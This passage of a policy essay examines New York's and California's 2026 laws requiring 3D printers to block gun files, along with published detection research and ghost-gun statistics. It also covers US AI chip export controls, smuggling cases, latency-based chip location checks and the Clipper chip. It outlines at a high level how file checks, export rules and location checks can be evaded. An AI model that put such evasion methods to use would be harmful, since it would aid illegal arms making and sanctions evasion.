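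Pressure on large sites has had mixed results. Thingiverse's removal of gun files in 2012 prompted Wilson to build a site devoted to them. Facebook banned links to such sites in 2018, and in 2025 Thingiverse agreed to screen uploads automatically after a request from the Manhattan district attorney. These measures make the files harder to find by accident, which may deter a curious teenager, but they do little to stop anyone looking for them. Owners of published AI model weights face the same problem, because copies remain available elsewhere. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people gave up looking for gun files because of these measures.

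Criminal cases have mostly concerned guns rather than the publication of files. States Newsroom's *More states restrict 3D-printed firearms* counted dozens of American cases in 2026 that involved making and distributing printed guns. One alleged dealer in New York was tied to at least eight shootings in New Jersey. California has brought a civil suit against the Gatalog Foundation and CTRLPew, and New Jersey has relied on the threat of prosecution to keep Defense Distributed from serving unlicensed residents. New Jersey's possession offence may be more useful to prosecutors, because it lets them charge someone when police find the files and evidence of a plan but no finished gun.

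The available crime figures can't show whether the rules reduced the number of printed guns. American police recovered and traced about 92,700 suspected home-made guns from 2017 to 2023, and federal officials linked those traces to 1,692 homicide-related offences. But the total includes guns built from kits, which need no design file. It could also rise or fall with the price of printers, the sale of kits or the effort police put into tracing. Even a separate count of printed guns would not show where makers got their files.

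## 3D printers required to refuse gun parts

In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could require every new 3D printer to check each job and block any that would print a gun. Legislators targeted the printers because nobody can reliably recall a gun file once it is online. Neither requirement applies yet, and neither may ever apply, because both depend on a finding that the technology is feasible.

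Making an untraceable gun was already illegal in both states before the 2026 laws. New York banned the sale, manufacture and ownership of guns without serial numbers in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York budget agreement establishes first ban on 3D-printed ghost guns*. The 2026 laws make the offence harder to commit, an approach Cheng calls structure.

### New York's law

New York's rule is in Part C of the state budget, which became law on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026) bars anyone from selling or delivering a 3D printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology". This technology prevents the printer from starting any job until an algorithm has checked that the file would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law leaves regulators to set how accurate the check must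 be.

The illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers, major components, and pistol converters. A converter, often called a switch, is a small device that makes a semi-automatic pistol fire continuously.

The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services, its Department of State and the State University of New York had 90 days, until late August 2026, to convene a working group of experts in fields such as 3D printing, AI and firearms regulation. The group then has a year to recommend standards, and the division has nine months after that to issue rules. The sales ban begins one year after the rules. If each step takes all the time allowed, the ban will begin around May 2029. If the group concludes that blocking is not technologically feasible, the division does not have to issue rules unless the group later finds that it is.

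The division may also build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer manufacturers and software developers. It would have to guard the library closely, because the same budget made it a misdemeanour to give such files to most people.

### California's law

California's AB 2047 passed its final Assembly vote 60 to 18, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2047* (2026). Gavin Newsom signed it on 26 September 2026, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026). It became Chapter 461 of that year's statutes.

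The final text, which CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, relies on ASTM International, a private organisation whose volunteer committees write technical standards. By July 2027, the state's Department of Justice must start checking every quarter whether ASTM has published a standard for gun-blocking technology in 3D printers. If a published standard shows that blocking is technologically feasible, the department has 24 months to set minimum performance requirements. It may adopt ASTM's standard, change it or borrow from another state's. The sales ban begins a year after the department publishes its requirements.

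If ASTM has not published a standard by 1 July 2029, the department no longer has to check. If ASTM publishes one just before then, the ban could begin as late as mid-2032.

ASTM has no duty to write a standard, and manufacturers can join its committees. Most printer manufacturers have little to gain from gun blocking and could delay the ban by not agreeing on a standard. The Stationers' Company, by contrast, wanted press controls because they hurt its competitors. A large company that already sells locked printers might want a strict standard for a similar reason, since smaller rivals could find it harder to meet.

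Gun-rights groups will probably challenge some of the ten gun laws that Newsom signed that day, according to *Newsom signs new gun control laws* (Zinshteyn, 2026). A lawsuit against AB 2047 may have to wait until the law imposes an obligation on someone.

### What the two laws require

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Division of Criminal Justice Services, after the working group's advice | Department of Justice, after ASTM publishes a standard |
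| When no ban follows | The working group finds blocking infeasible | ASTM publishes no standard by July 2029, or its standard does not show that blocking is feasible |
| When the ban begins | A year after the rules, by about May 2029 if the agencies meet their deadlines | A year after the requirements, possibly as late as mid-2032 |
| Machines | 3D printers, and machines that cut objects from a digital design | 3D printers |
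| What the machine must refuse | Guns, unfinished frames and receivers, major components, conversion parts | Guns and devices that convert them into machine guns |
| Exemptions | Buyers with both a state gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, if the attorney general approves | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, and any exceptions the department adds |
| Penalties | Court orders, restitution, lawsuits by people harmed, and $5,000 penalties for gun businesses | None stated |
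| Disabling the block | No separate offence | No separate offence |

New York's $5,000 penalty applies only to businesses that deal in guns, ammunition, gun parts or gun files, and a court counts it per gun-related product, not per printer. An electronics shop that sells an unblocked printer does not seem to face this penalty, although the attorney general could get a court order to stop the sales.

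California's exemption for props is also narrow. A film studio's workshop qualifies if its printers make nothing else, but a hobbyist who prints costume props at home does not.

Both states let people keep the printers they already own. Selling one without a block would be unlawful after the ban begins, because both laws cover individuals as well as shops. California's law applies only to transfers for payment, so an owner there could still give an old printer away.

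Neither law makes it an offence to disable the block, so hobbyists and repairers can modify their printers without risking prosecution, unlike scanner owners under the FCC's stricter design rules. But people could also share a way to remove the block, and the police could act only when somebody broke another law, for example by printing a gun.

Many descriptions of AB 2047 are based on earlier drafts. One draft would have banned, from 1 March 2029, printers without state-certified detection software, and a later one moved the date to 1 December. Manufacturers would have had to vouch for each model, and the state would have listed the models that complied. The list was still in the 15 June version, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). Early drafts also made it a crime to disable a printer's block on gun parts with intent to make guns.

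*California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*, from the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, explains how lawmakers replaced the fixed dates with a wait for ASTM. GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *AB 2047* (2026) still describes the 2029 ban and the new crime, beside a note that the bill has become law. *Leading the Way* (2026), a statement by the gun-control group Moms Demand Action, which supported the bill, on the day it passed, describes it as requiring blocking technology in consumer printers and does not make the ASTM condition clear.

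### How a printer would check a file

Roscoe, Hovany and colleagues (2026), in *SAMS*, describe how a design usually becomes a printed object. A designer draws the object in a computer program, which exports it as a mesh, a list of small triangles that cover the object's surface. The most common mesh format is STL. A second program, called a slicer, divides the mesh into thin layers and writes G-code, the list of movements the printer will make.

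An earlier draft of AB 2047 described two places to check for gun parts. In one design, the printer accepts G-code from only one slicer, which examines the mesh first. This is technically simpler because a mesh describes the shape directly, but owners can't choose their own software. In the other design, the printer's firmware examines G-code from any program. Owners can choose their slicer, but the printer has to work out the shape from a long list of movements, usually with a small processor.

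The simplest check compares each file with a library of known gun files. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each file and looks for the same hash in the library. Identical files always have the same hash, and a match is almost never a mistake, but even a tiny change to a file gives it a new hash. Roscoe and colleagues, who study sabotage of printed parts, point out that somebody can hide a hollow space in a part by adding a tiny four-sided shape that barely increases the size of the file. A change that small would also stop a gun file from matching the library.

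A more ambitious check would analyze the shape itself, perhaps with an AI model trained on examples of guns. It could catch altered copies and new designs, but it could also wrongly flag lawful objects as gun parts.

### Why gun parts are harder to recognise than banknotes

Gun parts carry no deliberate mark like the ones on banknotes, and their makers can also vary the design more than forgers can. A forger who distorts a note's image enough to fool the detector may spoil the fake, because it has to look real. A gun part only has to work, so its maker can change the outside, add decoration or join it to another object, as long as the working surfaces keep their dimensions.

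Many gun parts also look like ordinary hardware. A tube could be part of a barrel or a lamp, and a receiver is essentially a housing with holes and slots. Someone could print the pieces of a part as separate jobs and join them afterwards. The software would have to recognise each piece on its own, or keep a record of earlier jobs and work out how the pieces fit together. Many harmless objects, such as toys and film props, look very much like guns.

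AI may make a library of known files less useful. *On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (2026) examines programs that turn a picture into a printable 3D model and tests them on restricted objects, including gun receivers. If such a program produced a working part, the file would be new and match nothing in the library.

### Published detection tests

In *C3PO* (2018), Li, Ma and colleagues at Syracuse University and the University at Buffalo tested shape recognition on 22 models in ten categories, including pistols, revolvers, gun parts, toy guns, cups and horses. They ran the models through a slicer, turned the G-code into outline pictures from three directions, and rotated each object to produce 62,200 images. They trained a neural network on 51,840 of these and tested it on the other 10,360. The best version put 93.6 percent of the test images in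 the right category.

That figure probably overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues divided the images at random, so the network had almost certainly seen the same 22 objects from other angles during training. The test therefore gives little evidence of how the network would handle a design it had never seen. The models also included a prop Beretta and a rubber-band gun, so the network was learning to recognize objects that look like guns, whether or not they can fire a bullet.

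Li and colleagues also reported only overall accuracy, which treats confusing a pistol with a revolver the same as confusing a cup with a gun. They did not say how often the network mistook a lawful object for a weapon. Suppose the network wrongly flagged 6.4 percent of lawful jobs and caught 93.6 percent of gun parts. If 100 of the million jobs in section one's hypothetical city were gun parts, it would stop about 64,000 lawful jobs and 94 gun parts.

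The second test simulated cameras that photograph the object as it takes shape, for printers that cannot read the file. The software had to determine when it had enough images to classify the object. At the slowest setting it was right 78.4 percent of the time, but it needed an average of about 71 images, from prints that typically produced about 100. At the fastest setting it used about 19 images and was right only 14.6 percent of the time, little better than guessing among ten categories. A printer relying on such a camera would therefore often make most of a gun part before stopping.

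*Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2018), by many of the same researchers, reported a higher accuracy of 98.16 percent, using images only 28 pixels wide. If the network misclassified lawful jobs at the same rate as others, the hypothetical city's printers would still stop more than 18,000 of them.

### The case for blocking

Supporters point to the rapid growth of ghost guns, which are home-made guns without serial numbers. California police recovered 1,572 in 2019 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, according to Local News Matters (2024). People who can't legally buy from a licensed dealer, such as those with serious criminal records, can make an untraceable gun at home without a background check. In the announcement of AB 2047 (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, 2026), a Moms Demand Action volunteer described blocking the printing of gun parts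 as "shifting from reacting to gun violence to preventing it".

In August 2026, the gun-control group Everytown, which sponsored the bill, listed recent cases, including one in which Monterey County deputies arrested a convicted felon and found several guns, printed gun parts and conversion kits. Such cases show that criminals use 3D printers, but not how many of the guns police recover were made with them. Health professionals' organisations and district attorneys' offices also supported the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis.

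Blocking could be worthwhile even if experts can defeat it. A person who buys a cheap printer and downloads a popular file may not know how to alter a mesh or replace firmware. If the printer blocks the job, that person may give up, or may have to ask for help and risk being reported. A check that looked only for known files would stop some of these people and would hardly ever block a lawful job. Adobe made a similar choice when it rejected versions of its banknote detector that blocked too many ordinary pictures.

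The weakness of this argument is that one expert could publish altered versions of a popular gun file, and casual users would not need any skill to print them. People who make guns to sell have the most reason to look for such files.

### The general-purpose computer argument

In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security expert Schneier (2026) sympathises with New York's aims but predicts that the blocking technology "just won't work". He praised the banknote detector in 2004, but compares printer blocking to digital rights management, the software locks that companies put on films, music and e-books.

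The underlying argument comes from the writer Cory Doctorow, whom Schneier cites. A general-purpose computer can run any program written for it, and engineers do not know how to build one that runs every program except those a legislature bans. The closest they can get is an ordinary computer with a program that checks for the forbidden task and interrupts it. That program is useful only if the owner cannot remove it, so the manufacturer has to limit the owner's control of the machine. A rule against one use can therefore lead to a restriction on all unapproved software.

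A 3D printer is a small computer attached to motors and a heater. Many hobbyists already install open-source firmware on their printers, and an owner can replace the control board with one that doesn't check for gun parts. Some people build entire printers from components, so there is no manufacturer to install the check.

Doctorow's argument shows that a determined owner can escape a block, but not how many owners would. That depends on how easy the workaround is and how much they want one. Makers of phones and games consoles keep most owners from running unapproved software, often for years, because most owners never try. Banknote detectors also run on general-purpose computers, and the National Research Council was sure that they deterred casual forgers. Hobbyists who already modify their printers might remove the check just to keep their usual software, and then the block would mostly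 remain on the printers of people who never wanted a gun.

### Costs to lawful users

If regulators require a block that owners can't remove, the cheapest way to comply may be to lock all of the printer's software, as some Wi-Fi router manufacturers did with their routers after the FCC's 2015 guidance. New York's rules could have the same effect, because the state's working group has to recommend safeguards against circumvention. Owners would then depend on the manufacturer for repairs, improvements and security updates.

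Critics also worry about surveillance. New York defines the detection algorithm as a "software service", which seems to allow a company to check files on its own servers. Manufacturers may prefer this, because printers have little computing power and a central library is easier to update and keep secret. But the company would then receive every design its customers print, including inventors' unfinished products and personal medical devices. Neither law specifies how long a company may keep the files or when it may give them to the police. New York's working group is not required to address privacy or wrongly blocked jobs, although its performance standards could cover blocked jobs.

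Function creep is a plausible risk, because a printer that already checks every job for guns would need only a software update to check for other objects. The study of image-to-3D programs also tested knuckle dusters, bump keys for opening locks, and fake card-reader covers that thieves fit to cash machines. *C3PO*, by Li and colleagues, mentions copies of patented products as another misuse of 3D printing.

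AB 2047 drew opponents with quite different concerns. Those listed in a California Senate analysis include the American Civil Liberties Union's California branch, the California Rifle and Pistol Association and the YouTube channel 3D Printing Nerd. The digital-rights group EFF has also criticised printer blocking. Fabbaloo reported that dozens of people spoke at one committee meeting, all against the bill.

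### Regulating the parts instead

Governments can also regulate gun parts instead of printers. Since 1968, US federal law has required licensed manufacturers to put a serial number on a gun's frame or receiver and licensed dealers to keep sales records. Some companies avoided these rules by selling kits with an almost finished frame that buyers could complete at home. They treated the kits as parts, not guns, so they didn't add serial numbers or run background checks on buyers.

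In 2022 the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) issued a rule that treated many of these kits, and some unfinished frames, as firearms. Sellers challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStock* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch described one kit that a person could turn into a working pistol in about 20 minutes with common tools. The Court rejected only the claim that the rule was invalid in every case, so a seller could still argue that a particular part was too unfinished to count as a firearm.

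The kit rule applies to companies that have addresses and licences the government can revoke, and it places no burden on people who use printers for other purposes. But it does not cover frames that people print instead of buying, and the frame is the most important part of a printed gun.

States can instead regulate the parts that are hard to print. A barrel has to withstand the explosion that drives the bullet, so many home gun makers buy a metal one. From 2027, California's *SB 704* will require people to buy barrels in person from a licensed dealer. This may stop some people who can print everything else, though they could try to get a barrel in another state. The rule inconveniences gun owners who need a replacement barrel, rather than everyone who owns a 3D printer.

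### The fall in California's ghost guns

California police recovered 10,969 ghost guns in 2021 and 6,940 in 2025, a 37 percent drop, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Releases California Criminal Justice Statistical Reports for 2025* (2026). The 2025 total was still more than four times the 2019 total.

The California Department of Justice's *Crime Guns, Inspections, and Handguns in California* (2026) gives yearly totals for "crime guns", which are guns that police recover because somebody used them in a crime, may have done so, or possessed them illegally:

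| Year | With serial numbers | Without serial numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 42,822 | 3,369 |
| 2020 | 44,271 | 7,805 |
| 2021 | 47,221 | 13,251 |
| 2022 | 46,752 | 12,440 |
| 2023 | 46,978 | 10,603 |
| 2024 | 47,617 | 10,208 |
| 2025 | 46,288 | 8,877 |

Guns without serial numbers fell by 33 percent after 2021, while guns with serial numbers fell by only 2 percent. A general fall in gun crime or police seizures is therefore unlikely to explain most of the change. The difference also suggests that people did not switch to ordinary guns in large numbers.

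The timing fits the restrictions on kits, but the figures can't show how much the federal rule contributed, because at about the same time California passed its own ghost-gun laws, cities adopted local bans, and the state sued companies. The California Department of Justice (2026) also credits violence-prevention programmes with much of the wider fall in shootings. It adds that the ATF has reportedly moved 80 percent of the agents who investigated gun crime to immigration cases, so investigators may now be finding fewer illegal guns.

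The records have faults too. Police officers type in the details by hand, and agencies sometimes add guns from earlier years. A gun without a serial number is not always home-made, since the owner may have filed the number off or the gun may date from before 1968. In 2025, almost 2,000 of the guns without serial numbers were not identified as ghost guns.

These totals combine printed guns with guns built from kits, which is their main limitation for the debate over printers. If controls on kits led some people to buy printers instead, printed guns could have become more common while the total fell.

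## Export licences and location checks for AI chips

AI chips come from far fewer sources than 3D printers. Dozens of companies make 3D printers, a basic model costs a few hundred dollars, and some hobbyists build their own. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that train leading AI models, and AMD, Google and a few others design most of the rest. Nearly all of these designers rely on one manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, which made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city.

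Since October 2022, the United States has used this concentration to restrict China's supply, because it fears that advanced AI will strengthen China's military and economy. The concentration gives it less control once chips leave the factory. The Republic of Agora (2024) compares chips with the machines that print the finest chip patterns, which cost $350 million each and travel in 250 crates. Nvidia's H100 chip cost about $40,000, and one small freight box could hold 609 of them, worth about $24 million. The buyer would need little help from Nvidia afterwards.

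### The export rules in December 2026

An export licence covers particular goods, destinations and buyers, whereas equipment approval covers a radio's design. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses AI chip exports. When an application is subject to a "presumption of denial", BIS normally refuses it.

BIS ranks chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

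| Transaction | Rule |
|---|---|
| Selling Nvidia's newest chips to China | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Exporting chips like Nvidia's H200 from the US to China | Licence needed, which BIS considers case by case |
| Sending the same chips to China from another country | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Selling restricted chips to a Chinese company's foreign branch | Licence needed wherever the branch is |
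| Selling restricted chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence needed, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent |
| Supplying chips to a data centre that provides substantial computing power to Chinese companies | Licence needed anywhere in the world |

The case-by-case policy began in January 2026 and covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed. The Federal Register (2026) notice kept the presumption of denial for shipments from abroad. Exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, have an independent US laboratory test the chips, and check the buyer and any remote users, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS (2026) confirmed in May that Chinese companies' foreign operations also need licences.

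The United States has loosened some export rules while tightening others. In July the Federal Register published a rule that moved the United Arab Emirates into a group of countries that qualify for more licence exceptions.

The rule of 19 November 2026 closed a gap that BIS had created. In a 2009 opinion, which it reaffirmed in 2014, BIS said that selling computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore lawfully rent thousands of them in Malaysia. BIS said the new rule was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on shipments.

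Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 760 H100s, which would cost about $30 million. BIS adds together data centres that share the work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting the work among buildings. A data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips also needs a licence.

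Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so it may still change the rule. BIS also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from January 2025 that it said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

### How many chips reached China

American prosecutors have brought several large cases over chip smuggling. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) counts eleven defendants, two of whom have pleaded guilty, in cases from November 2025 to October 2026. Usually a front company bought the hardware in the United States and named a false recipient, and a broker in Southeast Asia then redirected the shipment. One alleged front was Janford Realtor of Tampa, Florida. In some cases smugglers also relabelled the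 goods, according to *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (EconoTimes, 2026).

In October federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on suspicion of helping to smuggle servers worth over $300 million, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Taiwan charged nine people in August over 130 servers containing Nvidia's advanced chips. The accused included an Nvidia manager and employees of the server maker Super Micro, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). Staff at the companies expected to keep the chips from smugglers may therefore have been helping them.

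Estimates of the total depend heavily on the method:

| Source | What it counted | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| C4ADS (2026), a research group that uses public records | Restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought from July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million |
| C4ADS | Shipments to China and Hong Kong through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, 2023–2025 | 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million |
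| US prosecutors, in Faisal's tally | Chips and servers in four criminal cases | About $974 million |
| The research firm SemiAnalysis | All restricted Nvidia chips that reached China | Enough to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of power |

The last figure comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about a million of them. At $40,000 each, they would cost about $40 billion, roughly forty times the value in the four prosecutions. The comparison is rough because newer chips use more power and do more work per watt.

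C4ADS thinks its totals are almost certainly too low because it counted only chips named in documents. It also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and found that its owners may have ties to China. The imports alone are not evidence of smuggling.

Besides smuggling finished chips, companies can evade export controls by deceiving a factory about who its customer is. The Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS. The November rule makes it harder for factories to treat a chip from an unapproved designer as unrestricted.

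AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud computing business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the November rule. The firm expects Chinese laboratories to train models in China and use foreign data centres mainly to answer users' requests.

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the leading Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Companies that want the export controls relaxed have a reason to stress the damage, but a shortage would also explain why people pay smugglers for chips.

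The controls have also encouraged Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rules, and redesigned its software around the slower connections between chips. The controls therefore seem to have delayed Chinese laboratories without stopping them, though nobody can know how fast they would have progressed with unlimited chips.

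### How a location check works

BIS licenses a sale but usually cannot see where the chips go next. A location check would help by requiring evidence that each chip is not in China. GPS is poorly suited to this because satellite signals rarely reach equipment inside data centres, as Tom's Hardware notes.

The leading proposal measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby:

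1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check its signature.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number is new each time.
4. The server checks the signature, which proves which chip replied, and stops the clock.

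If a message takes *t* milliseconds to reach the chip and return, the chip is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away, because light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond and the message covers the distance twice.

Suppose a company says its chip is in Johor, Malaysia, and the trusted server is across the strait in Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from the server.

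| Round trip | Greatest possible distance | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 milliseconds | 900 km | The chip cannot be in mainland China or Hainan |
| 12 milliseconds | 1,800 km | The same |
| 30 milliseconds | 4,500 km | The chip might be in China, or in Johor on a slow network |

Busy networks, indirect cables and the chip's signing time can only delay a reply. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance calculated from the speed of light. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. A fast enough reply can therefore show that a chip is not in China, but a slow reply does not prove that the chip was smuggled.

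*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank IAPS, treats proving that a chip is outside a restricted country as much easier than finding its exact location. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

The check works badly near China's border. Hanoi is little more than 100 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to reply in well under a millisecond, which ordinary networks seldom manage. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also put an ordinary computer near the server to reply in the chip's place. Chips on a private network, or boxed in a warehouse, would not reply at all. An inspector would have to visit them, and BIS has very few resources to spare, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

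*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges such a system feasible at a significant cost. It expects the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but argues that supporters have paid too little attention to the weaknesses. It recommends combining the messages with physical inspections, keeping one organisation responsible for each chip's intended location even if the chip changes hands, and having an independent body run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

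### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a companion bill followed in the House. According to CSIS, the original bill required controlled chips to have, before export, a security mechanism that could include regular location checks. It also required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. The bill gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a location-checking mechanism on chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose periodic on-site audits instead of electronic checks. She worries that an owner who knows when auditors are coming could move chips beforehand,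 and she considers the deadlines much too long.

At the start of December 2026, no location requirement had become law. Congress was considering adding the act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved different versions of the bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Senators were considering three chip-security bills for their version, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

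Manufacturers have been inconsistent about whether the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) repeats this account from MIT Technology Review and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing. But Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from communication delays, which supports Foster's account.

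### Metering and remote disabling

People often discuss location checks together with functions that would give outsiders much more information or power.

| Function | What an outsider could do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Learn roughly where a chip is | Working prototypes and optional Nvidia software; no legal requirement |
| Usage metering | Learn how much computing a chip has done, and perhaps what kind | Proposed as an export control; data centre operators already monitor their own chips' power use and temperature |
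| Remote disabling | Stop or slow a chip | Proposed; Nvidia says its chips have no such function |

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* distinguishes between checks on where a chip is, who is using it and what they are using it for. A location check covers only the first, so it would not reveal that a Chinese laboratory was renting a chip that really was in Malaysia.

Manufacturers can already restrict some uses of their chips. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards that ran at about half speed when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because miners were buying cards meant for gamers. Nvidia soon accidentally removed the limit from one model in a software update. The next year the mining company NiceHash released a program that removed it from most of the others. Anyone could download the program, which is consistent with Doctorow's argument about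 general-purpose computers.

Location checks could develop into remote control of chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* reports that existing methods can restrict where a chip works as well as show where it is. A government that can identify a chip in the wrong country may also want to switch it off.

### The case for the checks and the objections

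The strongest argument for location checks is that they could allow looser export rules. Every non-American buyer in the five countries that BIS added in November now needs a licence because some of their neighbours resell chips. BIS might license buyers more readily if they could prove where their chips were. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, argues that without such proof the government must choose between protecting American technology and selling it widely. CNAS, a Washington think tank, adds that the checks would show which distributors had sold the missing chips (CNAS 2025).

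Chip companies fear losing foreign customers. A government or bank that buys Nvidia chips may not want Washington to know where they are, and may suspect that the checking software does more than officials admit. It could buy from Huawei instead. The Action Fund replies that the software would reveal only an approximate region, not the models or data on the chip. That is true of the delay test itself, but buyers would still have to trust that the software does nothing else. Publishing its code would make that easier to check.

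In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and cited American proposals for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. The regulator had a motive to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips, so its complaint is weak evidence about the H20. But it does show that American companies can lose sales because of proposals in Congress before any law passes.

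Security researchers worry most about remote disabling. Anyone who stole the authority to disable chips could use it against hospitals and banks as well as smugglers, and a hardware flaw can be impossible to repair after sale. The delay test adds less risk, because a chip only needs to sign a number, but its keys and servers would still be targets for hackers. Nvidia argued more broadly against backdoors and kill switches in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*, citing the Clipper chip as a warning.

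### The Clipper chip, 1993–1996

The Clipper chip was an encryption chip for telephones that let American police listen to calls if they had legal authority. Officials feared that strong encryption would make wiretaps useless. In 1992 AT&T announced a device for ordinary customers to scramble their calls, and the government persuaded the company to use a chip designed by the National Security Agency (NSA) instead. The White House announced the plan in April 1993.

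Two telephones agreed on a new secret key for each call, and their chips used it to scramble the conversation. For the police, the sending chip also transmitted its serial number and a copy of the call's key, which it scrambled with a permanent key stored in the chip. The government kept that permanent key in two halves, one with the standards agency NIST and the other with the Treasury Department, so that no single agency could use it. Police with legal authority would read the serial number, get both halves, recover the call's key and listen. Cryptographers call this key escrow.

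The receiving chip would not decode a call unless the police data passed a check, which stopped users from leaving the data out. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that the check was only 16 bits long, allowing 65,536 possible values. A user could generate random blocks until one passed. The call would then be strongly encrypted, but the police would get meaningless data. On a prototype card that used the same system, each attempt took about 38 milliseconds, so 65,536 attempts took about 42 minutes. The delay made the method impractical for most phone calls, though less so for stored messages.

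Blaze's discovery embarrassed the government, but the plan was already in trouble. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 percent of Americans opposed it. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so outsiders could not test it fully. Clipper was a voluntary standard, and anyone who disliked it could use an alternative such as PGP, a free program with no government key. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that the US government could tap. Few private customers bought the AT&T device, and by 1996 the government had abandoned the chip.

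Supporters of location checks can point to differences from Clipper. The delay test reveals how far away a machine might be, whereas Clipper gave officials access to what people said. Software could replace Clipper but cannot replace thousands of advanced chips. A mandatory rule for Nvidia and AMD would reach most of the market at once, as the central banks' agreement with the Japanese copier association did. However, foreign distrust remains a problem, and Chinese chips will become better substitutes over time. Remote disabling would resemble Clipper much more closely, because it would let a government use a secret key to override the owner.

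### Individuals' own computers

The November rule does not apply to home computers. A person would need about 2,300 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards to reach 12 million TPP. Even if the performance of gaming cards doubled every two years, no single card would reach that level for more than 20 years.

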